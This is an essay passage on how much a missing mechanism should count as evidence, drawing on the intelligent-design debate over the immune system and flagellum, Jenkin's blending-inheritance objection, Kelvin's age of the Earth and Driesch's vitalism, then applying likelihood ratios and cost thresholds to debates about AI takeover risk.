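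Biologists still disagree about parts of this history. The current model places the capture of RAG2 in an early member of the branch of animals that includes sea urchins and vertebrates. *Identification of RAG-like transposons in protostomes suggests their ancient bilaterian origin* argues for an earlier origin, because similar transposons also occur in the branch that includes insects and oysters. Tao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The RAG key to vertebrate adaptive immunity*, trace RAG directly to a bacterial ancestor. Yakovenko, Agronin and colleagues (2021), in *Guardian of the Genome*, accept that both RAG genes came from a single transposon but dispute the standard account of how the shuffling system was assembled. They propose that RAG evolved together with a Transib transposon. Biologists have a broad outline of the route and physical evidence for several of its stages, but nobody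 has listed the mutations in order, or worked out what advantage each one gave and how large the populations were.

### Islands on the way to the flagellum

Biologists know less about how the bacterial flagellum evolved. The flagellum is a rotary motor that turns a long filament. In 2005 the usual reply to Behe was to cite the type III secretion system, which some bacteria use like a syringe to inject proteins into other cells. Most of its parts are related to parts of the flagellum. It can't propel anything, but it shows that a system can be useful without many of the flagellum's parts.

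Kenneth Miller, a cell biologist and critic of Behe, had offered the syringe as a possible precursor of the flagellum. DeWolf and colleagues objected that several biologists thought it was not one, and later research favors them on this point. In 2012 Sophie Abby and Eduardo Rocha compared the relevant genes across many bacterial genomes and concluded that the syringe evolved from the flagellum. The syringe is therefore probably not a step in the flagellum's evolution, but it still shows that a subset of the parts can do another job, which is enough to answer the claim that an incomplete flagellum must be useless.

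William Dembski, a mathematician and leading theorist of intelligent design, argued that even finding a precursor of the flagellum would not explain how it evolved. Discovering the Hawaiian Islands, he wrote, doesn't show that anyone can walk from Los Angeles to Tokyo. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that biologists have fully explained the flagellum's evolution, but it is less effective as support for design, because each related structure that biologists find makes the remaining gaps smaller. In 2020, for example, structural studies showed that the stationary part of the motor has five copies of one protein around two of another. Bacteria have other protein machines with the same arrangement, which use a flow of ions to do different work. Biologists can now point to relatives of both the flagellum's motor and its export machinery, but they have not agreed on the order in which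 the parts came together.

### Fifty-eight papers in court

In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted that biology students should be told about intelligent design. Eleven parents sued, and federal judge John E. Jones III heard the case, *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, in a six-week trial in 2005. Behe was the board's leading expert witness.

The parents' lawyer, Eric Rothschild, reminded Behe of his statement that the literature had no answers about the immune system, then gave him 58 peer-reviewed articles, nine books and several textbook chapters on how the immune system evolved. According to the transcript in Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, Behe replied that he had not read the books and had read only some of the articles, but he doubted that any of them gave a detailed, rigorous account based on random mutation and natural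 selection. He wanted a "step-by-step, mutation by mutation analysis", along with the size of the population, the value of each mutation to the animal and any harm it did. Rothschild asked whether Behe had tried to work these things out, and Behe answered that he was not confident that the system arose that way, so the study would not be fruitful.

In the ruling of December 20, 2005, Jones wrote that Behe had insisted that this evidence was not "good enough", but the phrase was Rothschild's. Behe had called some of the articles "wonderful" and said that they were "addressed to a different subject". The distinction was real, because evidence that RAG came from a transposon doesn't by itself show that every change along the way was random with respect to what the animal needed. But Behe had also searched the literature for "random mutation" without searching for "transposition", a kind of mutation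 named in several of the articles' titles, so he was likely to miss an account even if one existed.

Jones found that the argument for design depended on "a scientifically unreasonable burden of proof" for evolution. He was right about the standard that Behe described on the stand. The events happened some 500 million years ago, and the animals' population sizes and the exact order of their mutations are probably lost. Biologists would fail to meet Behe's standard whether or not the system evolved, so their failure is almost no evidence either way.

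The opinion has weaknesses too. Jones wrote that studies published between 1996 and 2002 had confirmed each element of the evolutionary hypothesis. That was too strong, because researchers found the predicted transposon only in 2005 and the first transposons with both RAG genes a decade later. DeWolf and colleagues point out that one of the papers handed to Behe, a 2004 *Nature* paper, called a key step in the evolution of these receptors "as yet untraceable". They conclude that nobody had refuted Behe's actual argument. They are right if his argument was that nobody had given a full sequence of steps. But in his 1996 book Behe had also predicted that anyone who tried to explain the system would be frustrated, and by 2005 that prediction was failing.

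They also complain that Jones copied 5,458 of the 6,004 words on whether intelligent design is science almost verbatim from a document that the parents' lawyers had submitted, and that he didn't need to decide the question because the board's religious motives were enough to settle the case. These points are reasons to give the opinion less weight as an independent judgment, but they don't affect what the immunologists had found. DeWolf and colleagues also cite the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects that a theory can be wrong and still be scientific, like Newton's physics. Jones took no position on whether the design arguments were true.

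### "Your pathetic level of detail"

If biologists owe a detailed mechanism, advocates of design may owe one too. In *If Only Darwinists Scrutinized Their Own Work* (August 2002), Dembski answered a critic who said that the movement showed little interest in explanatory models and tried to establish design by disproving the alternatives. Dembski asked what these alternatives were supposed to be.

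The subject came up again the next month on an internet forum for people interested in design. Dembski said his opponent was asking him to give as much detail about possible causes as the Darwinian side gave. The Panda's Thumb's *ID in their own words* records that he declined, saying "it's not ID's task to match your pathetic level of detail". Critics have quoted the remark ever since as an admission that the theory is empty.

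Dembski had given a reason, though. He said intelligent design is not a mechanistic theory. If a structure could not have arisen without an intelligence, its history may contain "fundamental discontinuities", and looking for a chain of small natural steps would make no sense where none existed. By this reasoning, someone who insists on such steps before considering design has assumed that design is false.

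This defense is coherent, but where biologists haven't found a route, design advocates can't tell a real discontinuity from an undiscovered path. In 2002, Dembski said that intelligent design was discovering discontinuities in irreducibly complex systems, and the immune system was one of Behe's main examples of such a system. The test-tube experiments had been done four years earlier, and Kapitonov and Jurka made their discovery three years later, so at least part of the supposed discontinuity was a gap in what people knew.

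Behe's position was similar. According to *Behe backs off 'mechanisms'*, a report on the trial, he had written that intelligent design theory focuses exclusively on proposed mechanisms for how complex structures arose. Asked in court to identify them, he said that the theory proposes no step-by-step mechanism. He also agreed that no peer-reviewed article gave a detailed, rigorous account of how the design of any biological system happened, so by the rule in "Publish or Perish", intelligent design should be abandoned too.

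### What a claim about a designer owes

People often recognize that something was designed without knowing how it was made. An archaeologist can identify a stone tool before working out how it was made. Behe said a person can recognize that a gun was designed from its structure alone, without knowing what it is for. Education Week (2005) reported from the trial that he also argued that inferring design doesn't require identifying the designer. So it would be unfair to demand that design advocates describe the designer's tools and methods step by step.

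But an archaeologist knows a lot about the people who made stone tools, such as what their hands could do and that they needed to cut meat. This knowledge makes some shapes of stone much more likely if a person worked on them. There is no comparable knowledge about a designer whom advocates describe only as intelligent. Lutz argues that for any designer who would probably have made the immune system as it is, it is just as easy to imagine another who would probably have made it differently or not at all. A claim compatible with all of these designers doesn't make any observation more or less likely, so no observation can count for or against it.

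Design advocates could fix this by saying something about what the designer wants and can do. Lutz suggests that they look for signs that designers grant human wishes according to a moral code, or that they answer questions. These proposals would be testable, and Lutz expects that they might well fail. Dembski has replied that designers are often innovators, so nobody should expect to predict what they will invent. He also says that his theory does predict a natural world full of complex, patterned structures. Dawes answers that the theory was supposed to explain these structures, so finding more of them is not an independent test.

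Dawes is nevertheless more generous to the design arguments than most critics are. He distinguishes three. The first is an attempt to establish design by ruling out natural law and chance. Dawes thinks it deserves the abuse it gets, partly because its probability calculations leave out natural selection. The second is inductive. In every case where people know the origin of a complex, purposeful arrangement of parts, an intelligent agent produced it, so such an agent probably produced living things too. The philosopher Kenneth Himma objects that all those agents were human, so the pattern supports conclusions only about things humans could have made. But John Stuart Mill, writing in the nineteenth century, thought the inference had real weight, and Dawes leaves the matter open. The third argument is that design is the best available explanation. Dawes thinks the second and third arguments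 are worthy of respect but fail because natural selection explains the same facts better.

If Dawes is right, the case against intelligent design doesn't depend on its lack of a mechanism. Its advocates need to give enough information about the designer to predict what people should find, which is less than a sequence of steps. People who forecast an AI takeover come closer to meeting this standard, even when they can't describe how it would happen, because they at least predict an outcome.

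### The odds in 1996 and 2005

The likelihood ratio rule shows how much the lack of a good account should have affected confidence in the claim that the gene-shuffling system arose through mutation and natural selection, without a designer. Here, a good account means a broad route with physical evidence for its main stages. As before, *a* is the chance that people would have found such an account by a given date if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance if it is false. The numbers below are only illustrations.

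In 1996 *a* was low because researchers had identified the RAG genes only around 1990, and nobody had sequenced the complete genome of any animal. The best evidence later came from the DNA of sea urchins, starfish and lancelets. If *a* was 0.1 and *b* was 0.02, the missing account multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. Someone who started at 50 percent should have dropped to about 48 percent.

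Behe evidently thought that *a* was much higher, because biochemists had been studying these systems for decades and had filled their journals with papers about how they worked. With *a* at 0.8, the same person's confidence would have dropped to about 17 percent. But most of that research was about how the systems work today, not how they arose, and the later discoveries depended on tools and genomes that researchers didn't have in 1996. The account was missing, as Behe said, but its absence was less surprising than he thought.

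Evidence for the transposon began to appear between 1996 and 2005. Suppose that, given that nobody had a good account in 1996, the chance of finding this much support by 2005 was 40 percent if the claim was true and 5 percent if it was false. Finding it multiplied the odds that the claim was true by 8, so the person at 48 percent should have moved to about 88 percent.

Nobody had a mutation-by-mutation account in 2005 either. Even if the claim was true, the chance of having one by then was tiny, perhaps one in a thousand. Its absence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.999, and the person stays at 88 percent. This is the arithmetic behind the judge's finding. Behe was free to ask for such an account, and producing one would be a remarkable achievement, but its absence was weak evidence for design.

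A design advocate could object to the figure of 5 percent. Behe said in court that design might work through changes in DNA, so perhaps a designer used a transposon. In that case, people would have been equally likely to find the evidence whether or not a designer was responsible. Then *b* equals *a*, and the discovery of 2005 shouldn't change anyone's mind. But *b* would also have equaled *a* in 1996, before the discoveries were made, so the gap in the literature that Behe complained about in his book would have been no evidence for design.

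### One bar, set beforehand

The two sides made different kinds of claim, so equal standards don't require them to supply the same kind of detail. It is reasonable to ask evolutionary biologists about the process they say produced the immune system, and to ask design advocates about the intelligence they say was responsible. But a missing answer should count equally against either side. If the lack of a full sequence of steps is a strong reason to doubt evolution, then the lack of any description of the designer should be a strong reason to doubt design. Dembski's refusal to provide detail is harder to accept because his own case relied on the detail that biologists hadn't provided.

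In debates about AI, likewise, a critic who rejects every takeover forecast that doesn't specify how an AI would gain control should be equally strict with optimists who don't specify how people would keep control. LeCun's proposal that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation describes a defense only in broad terms. Anyone who finds that level of detail sufficient can't reasonably demand that a takeover forecast lay out every step.

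It also helps to agree on the standard before the evidence comes in. Behe's demand in 2005 may have been what he had in mind all along. He said that by "no answers" he had meant no detailed, testable ones. But the book's sentence about the literature didn't say what would count as an answer, so readers couldn't tell whether the standard had changed. In 1996, both sides might have agreed that a transposon with a relative of RAG1 and ends like the signal sequences would strongly support the evolutionary account, and that a long, competent search that found nothing would count against it. Biologists would then have met the standard in 2005, but they couldn't have claimed success after the first suggestive similarity.

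One proposed test would have settled little even if both sides had agreed to it. Behe and another of the board's witnesses suggested that scientists try to grow a bacterial flagellum in the laboratory, though neither had tried this. Behe conceded that the experiment could not match real-world conditions, and the other witness accepted that it would test evolution and not design.

### Ancestry before mechanism

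Few biologists in 1996 started at 50 percent. A biologist who started at 99 percent would have ended at about 95 percent, even with Behe's high value of *a*. Such confidence needs a justification, which couldn't have come from knowing the steps.

Much of it came from evidence for common descent, the claim that living things share ancestors. Humans, chimpanzees and monkeys all carry the broken remains of the same gene for making vitamin C, as we would expect if they inherited it from an ancestor in which it had already broken. Thousands of such observations, from fossils, anatomy and DNA, support common descent without depending on how any one organ arose. They made it very probable that animals with antibodies descended from animals without them, long before anyone knew the steps in between. Sharks, for example, shuffle their antibody genes and the jawless lampreys don't, so the shuffling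 most likely evolved after their lines separated.

This evidence supports common descent, which Behe accepts and which DeWolf and colleagues say intelligent design doesn't dispute. The disagreement is over whether undirected mutation and selection produced the changes. Biologists relied on other general evidence for this mechanism. They had watched selection change living populations and had seen earlier gaps filled, such as the origin of whales from land animals. This evidence is good but less direct, so a biologist in 1996 should have been more confident that the immune system had simpler ancestors than that selection explained every step from them.

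Biologists in Darwin's time had even less evidence. Dawes, following the philosopher John Earman, thinks the theory of natural selection may have deserved a probability below one half in 1859. Dawes argues that it was still right to accept the theory because it explained many puzzling facts, drew on a familiar analogy with animal breeding, and gave researchers new questions to work on. A person can therefore have good reason to work with a theory even when too many details are missing to be confident that it is true.

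Someone who predicts an AI takeover but says the details can come later needs general evidence of this kind. So does a skeptic who expects an unnamed barrier to stop AI. Each also has to show that the evidence supports the claim in dispute. For example, evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable supports the claim that they will be powerful much more directly than it supports the claim that people will lose control of them.

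## Missing mechanisms in the debates over heredity and vitalism

Critics pointed out that evolutionary biologists lacked a mechanism long before Behe did. Darwin had no working account of heredity, and in the 1860s the engineer Fleeming Jenkin showed that this was a serious problem for natural selection. In the same decade, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth was too young for evolution to have happened as slowly as Darwin thought. Both had stronger arguments than Behe, but the theory of evolution by natural selection survived them. In embryology, the biologist Hans Driesch spent years looking for a mechanism of development, failed to find one, and concluded that none could exist.

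### One favored animal in a million

In June 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin anonymously published *The Origin of Species*, a review of Darwin's book. He accepted Darwin's facts but attacked the reasoning. Morris (1994) says Darwin came to think it the most valuable critique of the book he had ever read, but other historians doubt that it impressed him much.

Jenkin granted that natural selection could work on the ordinary variation found in every animal, such as slightly longer or shorter legs, and so could make hares faster. But it couldn't give them prehensile tails this way, because hares don't hang by their tails and would gain nothing from one that gripped slightly better. A new organ, he argued, would have to begin with what breeders called a sport, a rare individual born markedly different from the rest.

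Jenkin then worked out what would happen to a sport. Suppose a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, so an ordinary animal has a 1 percent chance of surviving. A sport with twice that chance still has a 98 percent chance of dying before it breeds. If it survives, it has to mate with an ordinary animal, and Jenkin assumed that the young would be halfway between their parents. The sport's advantage of 100 percent therefore falls to 50 percent in its young, 25 percent in their young, and about 3 percent after five generations.

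Biologists now call this blending inheritance. It seemed to match experience, since the children of a tall parent and a short one are often of medium height. Jenkin illustrated it with a racist story about a white sailor who is shipwrecked among Black islanders, becomes king, and fathers many children without turning the population white. Height and skin color look blended because each depends on many genes, but nobody knew that in 1867.

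Jenkin made an arithmetic mistake when he gave the sport and its mate 100 young. Ten thousand survivors make only 5,000 pairs, which at 100 young each would produce half a million animals rather than the million he assumed. The population would halve every generation, and *Jenkin Off* (2009) points out that on these assumptions all life would soon die out. If each pair has the 200 young needed to keep the population steady, the sport leaves on average three surviving children, seven or eight grandchildren and about 17 great-grandchildren. Each generation has half the advantage of the one before but more than twice as many members, so the advantage spreads thinly through the species instead of vanishing. An 1871 paper pointed out the mistake but was soon forgotten.

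Even with the numbers corrected, blending was bad for Darwin's theory. Natural selection works only if animals differ, and averaging two parents makes their young more alike. According to course notes from the University of Utah, blending halves the variance, the usual statistical measure of how much individuals differ, in every generation. Unless new differences kept arising at an enormous rate, selection would soon have almost no variation to act on.

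### Darwin's answers and Mendel's peas

In the 1869 edition of the *Origin*, Darwin conceded that a single variation, or sport, had "a very poor chance" of taking over, as *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* recounts. But he argued that some variations recur because similar bodies respond in similar ways to similar conditions. If many animals vary in the same direction at once, they aren't outnumbered as a lone sport is. This was a reasonable answer to the problem of sports, but it didn't explain why new variation should arise fast enough to replace what blending destroyed.

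Darwin also proposed a mechanism for heredity, which he called pangenesis. He suggested that every part of the body shed tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the young. His cousin Francis Galton tested this by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colors, and the recipients' young showed no sign of the donors' colors. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles traveled in the blood. Pangenesis was an incorrect how-possibly account with little evidence to support it.

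Jenkin had written that if all of a sport's descendants inherited its advantage at full strength, they would "shortly supplant the old species entirely", which would defeat the objection. He thought this contrary to ordinary experience. He also said that the theory would then no longer be Darwin's, because a new type that arose suddenly and bred true would amount to an unexplained creation.

Gregor Mendel, a monk who bred peas, had reported inheritance of roughly this kind in 1865, two years before the review. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. But about a quarter of the next generation had wrinkled seeds, and these were just as wrinkled as the original ones. Whatever caused the wrinkling had passed through a generation of round seeds without being diluted. Hardly anyone noticed Mendel's report until three botanists independently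 found the same pattern in 1900.

With undiluted inheritance, Jenkin's numbers give the opposite result. Suppose one copy of a gene doubles an animal's chance of survival. A carrier that survives has 200 young with its mate, about 100 of them inherit the gene, and 2 percent of those survive. One carrier has become two, and the number doubles each generation, reaching about 1,000 after ten. Memorial University's *Gregor Mendel 1867* uses a similar doubling to show that a new favorable trait can take over a population. Jenkin was still right that most sports die before they can breed, so a useful mutation may have to occur many times before it spreads.

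At first, many biologists thought Mendel's work counted against Darwin, because it seemed to show that evolution happens in jumps. In 1918, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many genes of small effect, each inherited as Mendel described, together produce the smooth variation in traits like height that Darwin had relied on. He also showed that Mendelian inheritance by itself preserves variance instead of halving it. *Interaction-based evolution* credits Fisher and others with reconciling Darwin's reliance on ordinary variation with Mendel's laws.

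Jenkin's objection was fair because natural selection can't work without a form of inheritance that preserves differences, and the form most people believed in did not preserve them. Behe, by contrast, wanted a list of mutations, which biologists could lack even if the theory was true. Jenkin's objection gave a reader in 1867 good reason to be less confident that selection was the main cause of evolution, but no reason to doubt common descent, which rested on other evidence. Many biologists around 1900 accepted common descent but doubted that selection was the main cause of evolution.

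### Ninety-eight million years

Jenkin also objected that physics allowed too little time for evolution. James recounts that Darwin had calculated in the first edition of the *Origin* that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the whole Earth was probably younger than that.

Kelvin's calculation in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) starts from the fact that the ground gets hotter with depth, by about 1°F for every 50 feet. Heat must therefore be flowing out of the Earth. Kelvin supposed that the Earth began as molten rock, solidified at about 7,000°F, and has been cooling ever since as heat passes through solid rock to the surface. Just after it solidified, very hot rock lay close beneath a cool surface, so the temperature rose steeply with depth. As the outer rock cooled, the rise became gentler.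 The age of the Earth is the time it took for the rise to fall to its present value:

age = V² / (π × κ × G²)

Here V is how much hotter the rock was than the surface at the start, G is the present rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. With V at 7,000°F, G at 1/50 and κ at 400 square feet per year, the formula gives an age close to Kelvin's answer of 98 million years. Because V is squared, raising it to 10,000°F doubles the age to about 200 million years.

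Kelvin allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years for the Earth's age because, he wrote, people were "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures. He considered other sources of heat. He thought slow chemical burning deep underground was extremely improbable, and he compared the endless cycle of chemical reactions proposed by the geologist Charles Lyell to a clock that winds itself forever. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million years. He also argued for a limited age from the Sun's supply of heat and from the slowing of the Earth's rotation by the tides.

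The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times Kelvin's upper limit.

England, Molnar and Richter showed in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that adding the known heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer. So the popular belief that he went wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity is mistaken. Heat moves so slowly through solid rock that in 98 million years only about the outermost hundred miles would have cooled noticeably. Radioactive heat from deeper down would have been trapped, like the rest of the heat in the interior.

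Kelvin wrongly assumed that heat could leave the Earth's interior only by conduction through solid rock. John Perry, one of his former assistants, recognized this in 1895. If hot rock deep inside the Earth can flow, it carries heat upward and keeps the underside of the crust hot, so the steep temperature gradient near the surface lasts far longer. Perry assumed a solid layer 30 miles thick over a well-stirred interior and got an age of two or three billion years, as Lienhard notes. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* describes how Perry tried and failed to convince the scientific establishment. Radioactivity did help settle the matter by giving geologists a way to date rocks directly. Kelvin's separate estimate of the Sun's age was wrong because nobody knew about nuclear fusion.

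Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years for the Earth's age covered his uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not the possibility that the formula described the wrong kind of planet. Detailed accounts often have this weakness, because it is much easier to estimate the error in a measured quantity than the chance of having left out a process.

The likelihood ratio rule can allow for that chance. Suppose a geologist in 1862 thought it 20 percent likely that the Earth was less than 400 million years old. Suppose also that a good physicist had a 90 percent chance of producing a convincing calculation like Kelvin's if the claim was true, and a 20 percent chance if it was false. The calculation multiplies the odds by 4.5, which raises the geologist's credence to about 53 percent. That large increase is justified, but the geologist should still give an older Earth about a 47 percent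 chance, even without finding anything wrong with the mathematics.

Most geologists couldn't explain how the Earth could be very old and still so hot inside, but they had independent evidence of its age in the thickness of the rocks. That evidence was rough. Darwin dropped the figure for the Weald from later editions, and Geikie (1902) still put the time since the earliest life at not much less than 100 million years. Geologists were right to resist Kelvin's lowest figures, though their own were also far too low.

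### Whole larvae from half an embryo

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux pierced one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that an embryo is a mosaic, in which dividing cells receive different shares of the hereditary material and each then develops by itself.

Hans Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins in 1891. He shook two-celled embryos until the cells separated, and watched a surviving cell divide into what looked like half of a normal embryo. He expected it to become half a larva, but by the next morning it had closed into a small, complete sphere, and it went on to become a small but whole larva. In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, Driesch recalled that things had turned out "as they were bound to do and not as I had expected". He also squeezed embryos between glass plates, which rearranged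 their nuclei, and still got normal larvae.

Bolduc (2023), in *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*, shows that Driesch spent most of the 1890s on mechanical theories before turning to a nonphysical explanation. In 1894 he proposed that cells respond to chemical signals according to their position, which resembles what biologists believe today. But in 1895 he cut slightly older embryos in two across the middle, and each half restored itself and formed a small gut with its sections in the right proportions. Each half had lost one of the poles that his theory used to fix the position of every cell. He couldn't see how a half embryo would set up a new system of positions, and in 1899 he gave up the mechanical theory.

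In his lectures of 1907, Driesch turned this failure into a proof that no machine builds the larva. If a machine did, any piece of the embryo that can form a whole larva would have to contain the complete machine. But these pieces vary in size and overlap, so the same cell would have to be one part of the machine in one piece and a different part in another. Driesch thought this absurd for any machine. He offered a second proof from heredity. All the eggs in an ovary descend from a single cell, and he argued that no complicated machine could be divided hundreds of times and stay whole. He concluded that something nonphysical, which he called entelechy, guides development. This is a form of vitalism, the view that living things depend on something beyond physics and chemistry.

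### What a machine can do

One of Driesch's premises, that the parts of a sea urchin embryo are interchangeable, was too strong. *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm* reports that when embryologists cut an unfertilized egg across its equator and fertilized both halves, the lower half developed almost normally, but the upper half became a hollow ball of cells with no gut. Cells separated at the two-cell or four-cell stage develop well because those divisions run from top to bottom, so each cell gets some of both regions.

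Driesch's larger mistake was to picture a machine as a fixed arrangement of parts, each with one job, so that removing a part would leave a gap. In the 1960s the biologist Lewis Wolpert described a system without this limitation, using the French flag as an example. A row of cells has to form a blue third, a white third and a red third, however long the row is. Suppose a chemical is plentiful at one end and scarce at the other, and every cell follows the same instructions to turn blue if the level is high, white if it is medium and red if it is low. If someone cuts the row in half and the remaining cells restore the high and low levels at their ends, they will form a smaller flag with all three colors. Each cell can play any role, as Driesch required, and nothing nonphysical is involved.

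The proof from heredity failed for a similar reason. Cells copy their DNA before they divide, so each new cell gets a complete set of instructions rather than a share of one machine.

Biologists have also found parts of the actual mechanism in sea urchins. The mother leaves slightly more messenger RNA for a protein called Panda on the side of the egg that will become the animal's back. Viswanathan, Chessel and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal TGF-β ligand Panda breaks the radial symmetry*, found that Panda blocks a receptor that another protein, Nodal, needs in order to act. Nodal promotes production of both itself and Lefty, a protein that spreads farther and suppresses Nodal. Together, Nodal and Lefty turn the slight difference in Panda into a sharp boundary between back and belly. *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation* suggests that a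 separated cell inherits part of the original difference in Panda, which may be enough to restart the process.

According to *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, the molecular mechanisms behind Driesch's result "remain poorly understood" more than a century later. Biologists were right to reject vitalism long before they could explain the experiment. They had found physical mechanisms for one living process after another, while entelechy had no measurable properties and led to no new predictions.

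Driesch admitted that his proof worked by exclusion. He had ruled out outside influences, chemical breakdown and machines, so something else had to be responsible, and he said he didn't see how science could argue otherwise. Such arguments sometimes succeed. In 1846 astronomers inferred an unseen planet because the known ones couldn't account for the orbit of Uranus. But they also calculated where to point a telescope, and found Neptune there. Driesch had no such check, so his proof depended on whether he had thought of every kind of machine. *Hans Drieschs Argumente für den Vitalismus* similarly concludes that his logic is sound or easily repaired, but that his premises about what a mechanism can do had no empirical basis. People who argue that no AI could do a certain task, because every method they have considered fails, also have to show that they have considered every possible method.

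Driesch's work was still useful because it accurately described what a mechanism would need to explain. Bolduc traces how later embryologists, including Wolpert, built their theories to solve the problem Driesch had posed.

### The three cases compared

| | Heredity, 1867 | Age of the Earth, 1862 | Vitalism, 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A form of inheritance that preserves differences | A way for an old Earth to stay hot near the surface | A physical process that rebuilds a whole from a part |
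| How hard people had looked | Breeders had long experience, but few counted traits over generations | Few had questioned the solid interior | About 20 years of experiments, without molecular tools |
| Reasonable view at the time | Species share ancestors; selection may not be the main cause of change | The Earth may well be under 400 million years old, but the model could be wrong | A physical process is probably at work, though nobody knows which |
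| What settled it | Mendel's rules and Fisher's mathematics | Radioactive dating, and evidence that rock in the interior flows | Success in explaining other living processes, then signals and genes |

The lack of a mechanism was stronger evidence against natural selection than against a physical explanation of development, because a mechanism of heredity was easier to find. Mendel needed a garden and several years of counting plants. If natural selection was the main cause of evolution, naturalists had perhaps a 40 percent chance of knowing a suitable form of inheritance by 1867, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of having found an equally convincing one if it wasn't. Not having one then lowers a 50 percent credence in natural selection as the main cause to 40 percent. In 1907, nobody could have found Panda or Nodal. If the chance of a good physical account of Driesch's larvae was 2 percent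 with a physical process and 1 percent without one, an 80 percent credence in a physical process stays at almost exactly 80 percent.

Mendel's paper also shows that an account can be missing from a debate even though it has already been published. Jenkin and Darwin argued about heredity as though nobody had solved the problem, but anyone who had read the paper and seen its importance could have told them otherwise.

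Perry had no such head start on Kelvin, but he had a good method. He asked which of Kelvin's assumptions would have to be false if the geologists were right about the age of the Earth.

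## Who has to supply the explanation

People who disagree about AI often say the burden of proof is on the other side. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim before others must accept it or act on it. But people use the phrase for a legal rule, for a speaker's duty in an argument, and for how probable a claim must be before anyone should act on it. A forecaster who fails one of these standards may still meet another.

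### Courts, arguments and decisions

A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so the law settles in advance which side loses in that situation. In a criminal trial, the prosecution loses unless it proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A juror could think guilt 80 percent likely and still be right to acquit, so an acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant is probably innocent. Someone who concludes that AI won't take over because forecasters haven't proved their case is making the same mistake as someone who takes an acquittal as proof of innocence.

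In an ordinary argument, nobody has to reach a verdict. People who make a claim should give reasons for it when asked, but they can't give every reason in advance. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76 percent of the conclusions in their podcast interviews. The duty to give reasons applies equally to people who say AI will take over and people who say it won't. Someone who says only "I don't know" doesn't have to give an argument, but also has no basis for planning as though the probability were zero.

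How confident people must be before they act depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Hahn and Oaksford make this point in their work on argument, and think that other writers have applied the legal idea of a burden of proof too freely outside the courtroom. The criminal standard of proof follows this principle. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury that gives guilt a probability of *p* should convict only if *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), which means above 10/11, or about 91 percent. In a civil case, where a wrong verdict is about equally bad for either side, the same calculation gives 50 percent.

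### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than C, which means

*p* > C/L.

For example, a power company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system will black out its region in the next ten years. Its engineers look for a way this could happen and don't find one. They had a 90 percent chance of finding a convincing route if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false, so the company should lower its estimate to about 3.4 percent.

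The company is considering a backup control room with no connection to the outside world, which would cost $10 million. The threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 percent, so the company should build it whether its credence is 20 percent or 3.4 percent. The expected loss it prevents falls from $200 million to $34 million, which is still more than it costs. The company is also considering disconnecting its whole network from the internet, which would cost $100 million and so has a threshold of 10 percent. The missing account changes that decision because it lowers the credence from 20 percent, where disconnecting is worth the money, to 3.4 percent, which is below the threshold.

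Both calculations assume the precaution would work. If it has only a chance *f* of preventing the loss, the threshold rises to C/(*f* × L). Engineers who don't know the route can't be sure a separate control room would help. If they give it a one in four chance, the threshold is 4 percent, so a 3.4 percent risk is too low to justify building it. A missing mechanism can therefore be a good reason to reject a specific precaution even when it is only weak evidence against the danger. It is a weaker reason to reject research into the danger, which *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* recommends along with caution.

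A precaution can restrict freedom as well as cost money. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discussed AI on the podcast EconTalk in 2023. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone who values those freedoms highly needs a higher probability of harm before accepting the precaution, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do.

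### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A common objection is that this rule could justify almost anything. If a loss is large enough, C/L becomes so small that hardly any probability falls below it. If a precaution's cost is equal in value to 8,000 lives, and extinction would kill 8 billion people, the threshold is one in a million. Counting future generations would lower it further. By this reasoning, you should hand your wallet to a stranger who threatens to kill a trillion people by magic, because you can't be certain enough that the stranger is lying. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

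One reply is that the stranger could have named any number, and the more deaths a person threatens, the less likely it is that they can cause them. Another is that the precaution might cause a disaster too. Cowen has argued that AI can help people deal with other existential risks, so halting it could conceivably lead to the extinction it was supposed to prevent. The rule should use the precaution's net effect, and nobody can tell whether a difference of one in a billion is an improvement.

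Some people would ignore any probability at or below a cutoff, such as one in a million. This gives bad results when there are many small risks. If a million independent disasters each have a one in a million chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 63 percent, so someone who ignored each of them would be ignoring a probable disaster.

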